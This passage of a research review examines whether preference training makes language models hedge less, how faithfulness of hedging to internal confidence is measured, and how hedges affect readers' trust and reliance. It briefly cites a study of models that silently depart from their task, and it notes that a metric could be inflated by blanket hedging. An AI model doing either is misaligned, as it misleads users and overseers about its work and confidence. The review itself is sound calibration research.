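|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' weights. By these counts, that is barely true for Mistral and false for the other two models, although the finished models may have been less confident on the bare prompts because those prompts were unfamiliar. The confidence measure may also add to the effect of the template. It averages the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so if nine tokens in a ten-token answer are predictable, the one that names the city needs a probability of only 0.6 for the average to reach 0.95. If the chat template leads a model to answer in full sentences,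 its measured confidence will rise even if the probability it gives the city stays the same.

Even without the template, training raised near-certain errors at least fourfold in all three models. Huang and colleagues followed one Llama model through its training stages and found that instruction tuning narrowed the range of likely answers, and that preference training then widened the lead of the most likely one. When they capped that lead during DPO on Mistral-7B, the model made up to 35.3% fewer near-certain errors than with ordinary DPO. This is good evidence that DPO contributes to overconfidence when developers run it for several passes through the data, as in this experiment.

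None of these figures measures hedging in words, which doesn't have to change when they do. For Tülu 3, Liu and colleagues found the same average faithfulness, 0.40, after instruction tuning and after DPO. Later training stages can undo part of an earlier change. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that training on examples of reasoning worsened the calibration of models' stated confidence on factual questions, and that models trained with reinforcement learning had partly recovered.

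#### Do open models represent commercial ones?

Most of this evidence comes from open models, whose developers publish intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Commercial assistants may use quite different wording. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin construction in both. Commercial models used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, but ten of the twelve open checkpoints used it less than 0.5 times. Studying those ten could not have explained why commercial models use the construction so often, because the checkpoints rarely used it.

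*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) comes closer to certainty and doubt by studying how models react when users end a question with "right?" or "maybe?". In four open training pipelines, the base models showed no "confidence gap", but every finished model showed one of 10 to 28 points. Recent frontier models resist these tags in a way that no stage of the open pipelines does, which suggests that their developers have added something the open recipes lack. Likewise, a finding that preference training reduces hedging in Tülu 3 or OLMo might not apply to the newest commercial assistants.

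### Changing one stage at a time

Consecutive published checkpoints often differ in more than the training method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning for the Olmo 3 Instruct model starts from a version already trained on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning, rather than from the base model, and adds 2.2 million more examples from different sources. Part of the DPO data comes from Delta Learning, a method that pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, so those pairs don't reflect any rater's preferences. If the stronger model happens to hedge less, DPO will teach the new model to hedge less too.

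The total effect measured after a training stage can also mislead, because it includes the effects of earlier stages. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured a different problem, models that silently depart from their task. The total effect was 8.7 points after instruction tuning and 2.3 times as large after DPO. But DPO started from the instruction-tuned model and itself added 11.5 points, 1.3 times as much as instruction tuning.

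A cleaner experiment would start every version from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint and change only what follows:

| Version | Further training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A | DPO on the original pairs | with the starting checkpoint: the whole effect of the stage |
| B | DPO on pairs whose two answers hedge equally | with A: the effect of choices between more and less hedged answers |
| C | the chosen answers alone, as instruction examples | with A: the effect of comparing answers, beyond reading the chosen ones |
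| D | DPO without safety-related prompts | with A: the effect of disclaimers and refusals |

Each version should have the same number of examples and training steps, so the researchers should train A on a random sample of its pairs that matches the size of the smaller sets. They should repeat each run with several random seeds, because a difference of a few points between two single runs may be chance. They should also use identical prompts and sampling settings, and test with and without the chat template. The base model, if included, needs sample questions and answers to show it the format. Half of these should contain a hedge and half should not, because the base model will copy the style of the samples.

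A change in accuracy can also look like a change in hedging. Suppose a model hedges 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and training lowers its share of wrong answers from 50% to 30%. Its overall hedging rate falls from 20% to 16%, even though it still hedges right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Reporting right and wrong answers separately avoids this error. Comparing only the questions on which both versions give the same answer is better still.

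Researchers can also hold the answer fixed and measure the probability a model gives each wording. Suppose that before DPO a model gives "I think it's Nouakchott" a probability of 0.20 and "The answer is Nouakchott" 0.60, and that afterward the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.78. The odds of the hedged wording relative to the plain one have fallen to 7.7% of their former value. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β = 0.1 gives a reward gap of −0.26, which corresponds to raters choosing the hedged wording 44% of the time. If raters actually chose it 48% of the time, the training exaggerated their preference for the plain wording. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which follows the word "Wait" through the training of reasoning models, adds a useful control. It inserts neutral filler as well as the marker, to separate the effect of the marker from the effect of extra words.

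A university group could run such experiments, at least on small models. To study whether one can detect a text in a model's training data, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the later training stages of OLMo 2 on a treated model and a control, using the original scripts. The starting models have only about a billion parameters, and much of the work ran on GPUs with 40 GB of memory. A model that small has learned fewer facts than a large assistant, so hedging would be warranted more often. Repeating the experiment at two or three sizes would show whether the effect of preference training grows or shrinks as models learn more.

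## Measuring whether the words match the model's confidence

If a model hedges less after preference training, its wording may match its confidence worse or better than before. It may now state guesses as facts, or it may only have stopped writing "I think" before answers it would give every time. Telling these apart requires an estimate of the model's intrinsic confidence, which researchers usually get by asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree.

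### Estimating confidence by asking again

Suppose a model writes that Nouakchott became Mauritania's capital in 1957, and researchers ask it the same question 20 more times. If an AI judge finds that 14 of the new answers don't contradict the claim, the model's confidence in it is 0.7.

In 2024, Yona and colleagues counted contradictions rather than differences in meaning, because models often add detail. If a model is asked repeatedly where Barack Obama was born and answers "Hawaii" half the time and "Honolulu, Hawaii" the other half, a test for identical meaning would indicate low confidence, even though the answers don't conflict.

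In longer answers, many claims appear only once. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues therefore count a new answer as half a contradiction if it neither supports nor contradicts the claim. AI judges seem to make these comparisons well. The judge agreed with people on 98% of the 300 examples that Liu and Cohan checked by hand.

Twenty answers still give only a rough estimate. With 14 out of 20, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 0.85. Even if a model's true confidence were 0.7 and its wording conveyed exactly 0.7, the measured gap between them would average about 0.08. These errors matter less when averaging over many answers than when judging a single one.

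The estimate also depends on how the researchers generate the new answers. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. When it is near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so it appears certain of everything. Liu and Cohan used a temperature of 1 for most models but the developer's recommended settings for the Qwen3 family, which makes comparisons between families less exact. Liu and colleagues report using beam search, which looks for the 20 most likely wordings instead of drawing 20 at random, so the share of answers that agree is not quite the chance that the model's next answer would agree.

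### Token probabilities and probes

Sampling takes a lot of work, with 20 more answers and 60 judgments for a response with three claims. Multiplying the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer takes less work, but the result depends heavily on wording. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, even if the model would name the same city every time. The probability is also split among equivalent answers, such as "Nouakchott" and "It's Nouakchott".

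Researchers can also ask the model whether its answer is true and read off the probability it gives to "true", or ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. Liu and colleagues tried five alternatives to sampling on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works. The models' wording agreed poorly with nearly all of these measures, which they give as a reason for using sampling in their main experiments.

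That reason is weak, because if researchers choose the measure of confidence that best fits a model's words, the words will look more faithful than under other reasonable measures. A better argument for sampling is that its result has a clear meaning, since it estimates whether the model would say the same thing again.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Once trained, it needs only one answer, but researchers usually train it on answers they have marked right or wrong, so it estimates correctness rather than consistency. Yona and colleagues (2026) point out that such probes often work poorly on kinds of question they weren't trained on. A probe trained to predict the sampling result would be a closer substitute for sampling, though it would also reproduce sampling's errors.

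### Why a consistent model can be wrong

Sampling can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. In 2024, Yona and colleagues imagined a model that had learned false claims from conspiracy channels. It might repeat one of them in all 20 sampled answers, so its intrinsic confidence would be 1. Faithful calibration would then require it to state the falsehood without hedging, which readers would not want.

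Confidence does carry some information about correctness. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed in 2026, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 70% to 85% of the time. To see what this means in practice, they simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and whose confidence is well calibrated. They then had it withhold its least confident answers until only 5% of questions received a wrong answer:

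| Right answer has higher confidence than wrong one | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|
| 71% of the time | 52% |
| 85% of the time | about 28% |
| at least 95% of the time | less than 5% |

They use these figures to argue that a model should hedge its doubtful answers rather than withhold them, because hedging keeps the right answers available and warns readers about many of the wrong ones.

### Scoring a response

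The faithfulness score, one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence, can hide a serious error in a single claim. Take this invented response:

> Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania. It has 1.4 million inhabitants. I think it became the capital in 1957.

| Claim | Decisiveness | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouakchott is the capital | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| It has 1.4 million inhabitants | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
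| It became the capital in 1957 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gaps average 0.3, so the response scores 0.7. Nearly all of the loss comes from the second claim, which the model states flatly although most of its other answers contradict it. A response with three gaps of 0.3 would get the same score, though none of its claims would be as misleading. The score also ignores the direction of each gap, so it can't show whether training has made a model overconfident or too cautious. Also reporting the average of decisiveness minus confidence, which is +0.3 here, would show the direction.

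### Averaging over confidence levels

A simple average over responses is seriously flawed because it can give a high score to a model that never hedges. Such a model's decisiveness is always 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. With an average confidence of 0.8, it would score 0.8, even though its wording wouldn't help readers tell which answers to doubt. Preference training that made the model more consistent would raise the score further.

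In 2024, Yona and colleagues introduced conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort responses into ten levels of confidence, average the faithfulness within each level, and then average the ten results with equal weight. A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 at the lowest level, 0.15 at the next, and so on up to 0.95, so its cMFG is 0.5.

They tested five Gemini and GPT models, which have since been replaced. Without instructions to hedge, the models didn't hedge at all and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but the link between their wording and confidence was still weak. *MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues put the typical range for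 state-of-the-art models at 0.5 to 0.7.

They describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is independent of its confidence. That is true of a model that never hedges, but not of every such model. These are the scores for some simple strategies when answers occur at all ten levels of confidence:

| Strategy | cMFG |
|---|---|
| never hedge (decisiveness 1.0) | 0.50 |
| pick a decisiveness at random between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
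| say "probably" every time (0.7) | 0.71 |
| say "the odds are about even" every time (0.5) | 0.75 |

The last two strategies are useless to a reader, because every answer sounds the same. They still score well because a middling decisiveness is never very far from the model's confidence. A model could therefore reach the top of the 0.5 to 0.7 range simply by hedging every answer. An increase in cMFG shows that wording has become more informative only if decisiveness also rises and falls with confidence, so studies should report that correlation alongside the score.

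Missing levels of confidence can distort the score too. If researchers skip the empty levels, a model that never hedges scores 0.75 when all its answers have a confidence above 0.5, and 0.25 when all are below 0.5. In *MetaFaith*, two models scored 0.00 on a test where models judge whether an answer contains a hallucination. To score that low, a model would have to state almost every answer with full confidence and then contradict it almost every time, so a problem with the measurement seems more likely.

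Another limitation of cMFG is that it excludes refusals. In the 2024 experiments, models declined to answer about 1% of questions normally and 10% when told to express uncertainty. A change in the refusal rate can therefore shift both cMFG and the hedging rate.

### Could a model use words in its own sense?

Decisiveness depends on how people understand a phrase, but a model might use the phrase differently. For example, it might say "perhaps" only when it is 90% sure. Readers would misunderstand the word at first, but they could learn what the model meant by it, or software could translate it into a percentage. Either would work only if the model used the word the same way across tasks.

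Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured how often a model is right when it uses each marker of certainty or doubt. On one set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers and was right in 20 of them, or 65%. They did this for seven models on seven datasets, including math problems, medical exam questions and legal cases.

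A marker's accuracy on part of a dataset predicted its accuracy on the rest with an average error of 8 percentage points. On a different dataset, the error was 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points from asking the models for a percentage. The markers' ranking by accuracy also changed between datasets. If "pretty sure" accompanied more right answers than "likely" on one dataset, the reverse was often true on another. The average rank correlation between datasets was 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

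But accuracy is a questionable test of whether a model gives words its own consistent meanings. On a harder dataset, a model will be wrong more often when it says "fairly certain", even if it uses the phrase only at the same level of internal confidence. The results fit this explanation, since a marker's accuracy correlated with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset at 0.76 on average.

### The confidence behind each marker

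Liu and Cohan removed this problem in May 2026 by replacing accuracy with intrinsic confidence. They define a marker's internal confidence as the model's average confidence in the sentences that contain it. If a model uses "probably" in four sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the marker's internal confidence on that task is 0.7. They calculated this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets, and ignored markers that appeared fewer than ten times. They treated the absence of a hedge as its own marker.

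Here are some of the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Marker | Obscure trivia | Spotting hallucinations | Science exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The model was more confident when it wrote "possibly" on the science exam than when it wrote "probably" about trivia, so a reader who had learned what its words meant on one task would misread them on the other.

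Across all the models, a marker's average differed from the model's confidence in a new sentence by 0.08 to 0.16 on the same task and by 0.12 to 0.29 on a different task. The error was larger on the different task for every model. Many different hedges also stood for much the same confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the markers' averages was only 8% to 29% of the mean, depending on the model. Larger models tended to use their markers more consistently from task to task, but didn't distinguish between them any better.

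The order of the markers seemed more stable, but much of this came from the unhedged sentences, which usually had high confidence. With those sentences included, the median rank correlation between datasets was 0.77. After Liu and Cohan removed them, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, and the median was 0.39. GPT-5's fell from 0.83 to 0.33, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.76 to 0.03.

A small example shows how one item can matter so much. Suppose a model's hedges rank "probably", "likely", "might", "possibly" on one task and "might", "probably", "possibly", "likely" on another. The rank correlation is zero. Adding plain statements as a fifth marker that ranks first on both tasks raises it to 0.5, although the order of the hedges is no more stable. So these models distinguish hedging from not hedging fairly reliably, but distinguish between different hedges much less reliably.

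#### Has the meaning of the word changed?

Liu and Cohan conclude that models don't consistently apply even their own scale of confidence. Their evidence is good but not conclusive.

The average confidence of answers containing a marker can change even if the model's rule for using that marker stays the same. Suppose a model writes "likely" whenever its confidence is between 0.5 and 1. Most of these answers might have a confidence near 0.6 on hard questions and near 0.95 on easy ones, so the average would be about 0.35 higher on the easy questions under the same rule. Comparing answers with the same confidence would be a better test. If a model with a confidence of 0.7 writes "likely" on one task and "possibly" on another, its use of the words has changed.

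The instructions may also have added to the instability. The models were told to convey uncertainty by "precisely hedging" and to provide only the hedged answer. On an easy exam, a model that follows this literally must hedge even when its internal confidence is high, which would raise the average confidence measured for every hedge. GPT-5, for example, answered one question with "It was likely Brent", although none of its other answers contradicted this. Ordinary conversations, in which models hedge less often, might show a clearer pattern.

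### Prompting for faithful wording

The simplest way to try to improve faithfulness is to prompt the model for it. Liu and colleagues first tried 12 kinds of prompt, including worked examples, promises of a reward and a metaphor comparing the model to a light bulb that dims when unsure. These prompts raised cMFG by at most about 0.1 over a plain request to hedge, and some lowered it. For example, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that it had a shy personality reduced its score from 0.59 to 0.55.

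Their own method, MetaFaith, uses another language model to write a system prompt. The prompt tells the model being tested that it is good at sensing its own confidence, an ability psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. The most successful version also gives examples of hedges, drawn from a survey of how people understand them. Because the method needs no access to the model's weights, it also works on commercial models, unlike the fine-tuning in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*.

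MetaFaith improved faithfulness by up to 61% and left accuracy largely unchanged. Human annotators preferred its responses to those from the plain request 83% of the time. Liu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the prompt separately. These are the cMFG scores on PopQA with prompts that GPT-4o wrote:

| Model | Plain request | Hedge examples only | Self-awareness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
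| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Liu and colleagues call the self-awareness part crucial, but the hedge examples alone produced between about half and five-sixths of the improvement. This makes it hard to tell how much the prompt helps a model consult its own confidence and how much it just encourages more varied or more frequent hedging. None of the scores is above the 0.75 that a model would get by calling the odds "about even" every time. The scores don't show that the models did this, but cMFG alone can't rule out that part of the gain came from hedging more.

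A later result makes this possibility more plausible. Liu and Cohan gave four models a shorter prompt of the same kind, which described the models' self-awareness but listed no hedges, and the models' markers became less distinct from one another. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of the markers' internal confidence fell from 29% to 13% of the mean, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 22% to 15%. Errors in predicting confidence from a marker on the same task also rose slightly for all four models.

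A prompt that makes a model replace plainly stated guesses with moderate hedges shrinks the average gap between wording and confidence. But if the model then uses "probably", "likely" and "possibly" almost interchangeably, a reader learns little about its confidence from the word it chose. A developer who adopts such a prompt should check both the average gap and whether the choice of hedge tracks confidence.

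### Comparing training stages

None of this yet shows what preference training does. *MetaFaith* has some relevant figures for Tulu 3, whose version with 8 billion parameters developers trained from the Llama 3.1 base model. The last column gives the rank correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across combinations of dataset and prompt:

| Stage | cMFG, no instruction | cMFG, best simple prompt | Correlation |
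|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| After DPO | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Liu and colleagues suggest, based on the rise from 0.52 to 0.55, that reinforcement learning may help models follow requests to express uncertainty. But the rise is very small, and the score falls slightly without such a request. The correlation changes much more. Before DPO, the model tended to sound more confident where it was more confident, but afterward there was no clear relation between the two.

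This would be an important effect of preference training, and cMFG barely reflects it. But the evidence is weak. Each correlation is based on 50 combinations of the same ten datasets and five prompts. It compares averages for whole datasets, so it can't show whether the model hedged the answers it was less confident in within a dataset. The correlation also wasn't high for every base model. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it was only 0.14, compared with 0.05 for the finished model.

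It is still unknown whether preference training makes individual markers less stable. Liu and Cohan tested only preference-trained models and left the comparison with instruction-tuned versions to future work. That comparison will require a large set of questions. If training cuts a marker's frequency from 4% of answers to 0.4%, a thousand questions will yield 40 uses before training and only four after, fewer than Liu and Cohan's minimum of ten.

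## Testing whether readers' trust follows the words

A hedge helps readers only if it changes what they do. Someone who asks for the capital of Mauritania and gets "I think it's Nouakchott" might tell a researcher that the chatbot seems less trustworthy, then copy the answer into an essay anyway. Someone else might say they trust it completely and still look the answer up out of habit. Studies of readers measure different things, so results that seem to conflict may not:

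- Stated trust is what people report, either as a rating of the system or as the probability they give that an answer is right.
- Reliance is acting on an answer without checking it. Researchers often measure agreement with the system instead, although a person might have reached the same answer alone.
- Final accuracy is how often people end up with the right answer.

A hedge can lower trust and reliance without improving accuracy, for instance if the reader replaces the model's answer with a worse guess.

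### A game in which people learn the markers

Zhou and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on reliance. In their test of opening phrases, 25 people each saw 106 questions about little-known capitals, with replies from an imaginary AI called Marvin that began with phrases such as "I'm fairly certain it's". People relied on Marvin, instead of looking the answer up, nearly 90% of the time after either certainty markers or plain openings, and about 10% of the time after hedges. A model that stops hedging therefore sounds about as sure as one that says "definitely".

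In three more settings, each with 25 new people, the researchers showed Marvin's whole answer and gave feedback after each of 50 rounds. People gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up. Half the answers were wrong, so a person who always relied on Marvin would score zero.

When every right answer had a certainty marker and every wrong answer had a hedge, people learned the pattern quickly. After 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the answers with certainty markers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Over the whole game, they made the right decision 97% of the time, either relying on a right answer or looking up a wrong one.

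In another setting, Marvin gave five wrong answers with certainty markers during the first 20 rounds. People made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the next 30, although the markers were reliable again. In the last setting, Marvin instead hedged five right answers. People did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%.

Zhou and colleagues call people in the setting with confident errors overreliant because they relied on 81% of the answers with certainty markers, when only 66% of those answers were right. But under the game's rules, relying on such an answer earned about a third of a point on average, while looking it up earned nothing. Someone who followed every marker would have made the right decision in 75% of these rounds, almost exactly the rate people achieved. Marvin's misleading markers caused the early losses, which readers had little chance of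 avoiding.

The later losses are better evidence of lasting harm, but an average of 86% could describe quite different groups. If a quarter of the people, about six of the 25, gave up on Marvin and looked up everything, they would be right half the time. The average would still be 86% if everyone else recovered to 98%. The scoring may also have made confident errors more memorable, since people lost a point when they relied on a wrong answer but only missed gaining a point when they looked up a right one.

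The researchers excluded the 20% of participants who performed worst, to remove those who weren't trying. This probably raised the scores and may have removed some people who were trying but found the markers confusing. The task was also artificial. Nobody looked anything up, so checking took no time, and people had little to go on except the markers. Chatbot users, unlike the participants, seldom learn within seconds whether an answer was right. The game shows that people can learn to use reliable markers, but not how often they do so in ordinary life.

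### People who can check an answer, and people who can't

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured all three outcomes in one experiment with 404 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Three groups also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so people could not use a hedge to tell whether an answer was right.

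| What people saw | Gave the AI's answer | Final answer right | Willing to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly between the two hedged groups, although Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters. Within the groups, impersonal hedges actually had the larger effect, lowering agreement with the answers they introduced by 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for first-person hedges. The clearest difference was in people's willingness to use the system, which was significantly lower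 with first-person hedges than with impersonal ones.

Although the hedges were random, they made people more accurate. In the first-person group, people were right about 76% of the time when the AI hedged and 74% when it didn't, compared with 64% for people who saw no hedges. The hedges apparently made them more careful about all of the AI's answers, including the unhedged ones.

Relying less on the AI helped because it was no more accurate than chance, while people who searched for themselves were right 74% of the time. Suppose random hedges persuade people to replace 20% of the AI's answers with their own. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy rises by about 5 points (20% of the 24-point difference). If it is right 95% of the time, their accuracy falls by about 4 points, and they also spend time searching. The experiment is good evidence that hedges reduce reliance on an inaccurate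 system, but it can't show that they help people using an accurate one.

The study also shows why asking people about their behavior isn't enough. Across the three AI groups, people said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of their answers, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the links' titles.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) instead measured people's stated confidence, in experiments with 301 participants. They read answers from three older models and gave the probability that each was right. They gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence, estimated from token probabilities, was higher for the right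 answer 75% to 78% of the time. That internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that their ordinary explanations didn't convey to readers.

The researchers then had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose with each step. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preference training may contribute to the problem, because raters prefer long, detailed explanations. If so, training could make readers more confident by lengthening explanations, even if it didn't remove any hedges.

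Matching the wording to the model's confidence brought readers' confidence closer to the truth. The researchers tested this after the experiment by selecting the responses whose wording happened to match. So nobody used a system whose hedges were consistently informative. With such a system, people might have learned to use the hedges better, as Marvin's players did.

Even then, people's final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could use only their own knowledge and the model's explanation. Across the experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer may be wrong helps little when people have no better way to find the right one, which probably explains much of the difference from the medical experiment, where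 people could search.

### Hedges on exactly the wrong answers

Hedges should help most when they mark only errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) tested this using recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and GPT-4.1 picks one of 24 similar pieces. The person can't see the choice. In the study, 210 people read these exchanges as if they were giving the instructions and said whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. These are intended actions, so the study measures something close to reliance but not final accuracy.

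Each person saw one of five versions. The last two columns below combine the acceptance rates into the share of right decisions, meaning right moves accepted plus wrong moves not accepted. One column uses the model's actual accuracy in the study, 36%, and the other uses a hypothetical accuracy of 90%.

| What people saw | Accept right moves | Accept wrong moves | Right decisions, 36% model | Right decisions, 90% model |
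|---|---|---|---|---|
| original message | 79% | 78% | 42% | 73% |
| with a description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 56% | 75% |
| description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% | 73% |
| description, with hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% | 59% |
| original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% | 68% | 65% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Even without any marker of doubt, describing the piece helped considerably, because people could compare the description with their instruction. The researchers then added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance fell from 59% to 34% on the hedged moves and from 51% to 37% on the wrong moves left unhedged. The second drop again suggests that seeing some hedges makes people more careful in general.

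A real system can't identify which of its moves are wrong, so the fourth version added a hedge whenever the model's stated probabilities were widely spread over the pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which wasn't statistically significant, and acceptance of the hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%. People accepted slightly more of the unhedged errors, 62% instead of 56%, perhaps because they took the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

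Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly targeted hedges can do more harm than good. The result is weaker evidence about hedging from a model's own confidence in general, because the signal they used was nearly useless on these moves. Of the hedged moves, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so random hedges would have done almost as well. The model's stated confidence in its chosen piece also separated right moves from wrong ones no better than chance. Other confidence signals do considerably better on factual questions, but hedges based on them still need testing.

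As the last column of the table shows, when a model is right 90% of the time, hedging only its wrong moves produces no more right decisions than the original message. People accept slightly fewer right moves, which could be chance, and far fewer wrong ones, but right moves are so much more common that the small drop outweighs the large one. The calculation assumes that people would accept moves from a better model at the same rates, but they might learn to trust its unhedged moves. Accepting a wrong move may also do far more harm than asking an unnecessary question.

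### When people find out whether the answer was right

Few readers in these studies learned whether an answer was right before judging the system. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked for people's opinions both before and after they learned this. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a single chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with no indicator, a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or source icons and a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" or "Not many sources list these same instructions".

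Before people knew whether an answer was right, high confidence raised its perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, a small effect of about a sixth of the typical spread between people's ratings. The effect did not differ detectably whether confidence was expressed in words, labels or percentages. People trusted right answers only slightly more than wrong ones.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if it was and fell by 1.42 if it wasn't, and the kind of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Confident wording may still have had a lasting effect, because the comparison averages high- and low-confidence versions of each indicator, and opposite effects could have canceled out.

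Trust fell further after high-confidence indicators than after low-confidence ones, by 0.57 points compared with 0.41, averaged over right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues relate this to how harshly people judge confident errors. But high confidence also raised trust at the start, so trust could fall further without ending up lower. Since each person saw only one answer, the study also can't show whether people come to rely on an indicator that repeatedly proves right.

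The eight chatbot users they interviewed understood confidence in different ways. One took "very confident" to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. Even a well-calibrated label can therefore discourage readers from checking an answer because they misunderstand what the label means.

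Stated trust may respond weakly to warnings of any kind. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated paragraphs of advice with different disclaimers. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 across 378 ratings. Most people found the paragraphs credible whatever the disclaimer, yet they said the disclaimers had influenced them moderately. Like the gap between reported and actual link clicks, this mismatch is a reason not to rely on people's own accounts of how a warning affects them.

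### What people want from human advisers

Psychologists studied confident advice long before chatbots existed. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, a post by a social psychologist, describes a common finding called the "confidence heuristic": people are most persuasive when they speak with confidence. Trusting confident people is reasonable if they usually know more, but it becomes a problem when a speaker's confidence has little to do with knowledge, as with a model that states everything flatly.

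People can revise this habit when they learn about an error. In 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had mock jurors read testimony from witnesses. At first, jurors found the more confident witness more credible. When both witnesses turned out to be wrong about a detail, jurors preferred the one who had been unsure of it. They now judged the witnesses by whether their confidence had matched the facts. Chatbot users could do the same, but only if they discover the errors, which they may not do if they never check an answer such as "It's Nouadhibou".

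Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested separately whether people dislike unsure advisers and whether they dislike uncertain advice. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants made forecasts with the help of an adviser. They gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but not to advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the exception was that people disliked hearing "probably" from otherwise confident advisers. When participants chose directly between two advisers, most preferred the one who included uncertainty.

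A follow-up by Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people would use an adviser's forecast instead of their own, which is a closer measure of reliance. In all but one of the studies, people tended to choose the adviser's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval, though the difference wasn't always significant. So expressing uncertainty can increase reliance as well as reduce it. The post on climate scientists likewise reports that some uncertainty in their predictions can make them more credible, up to a point.

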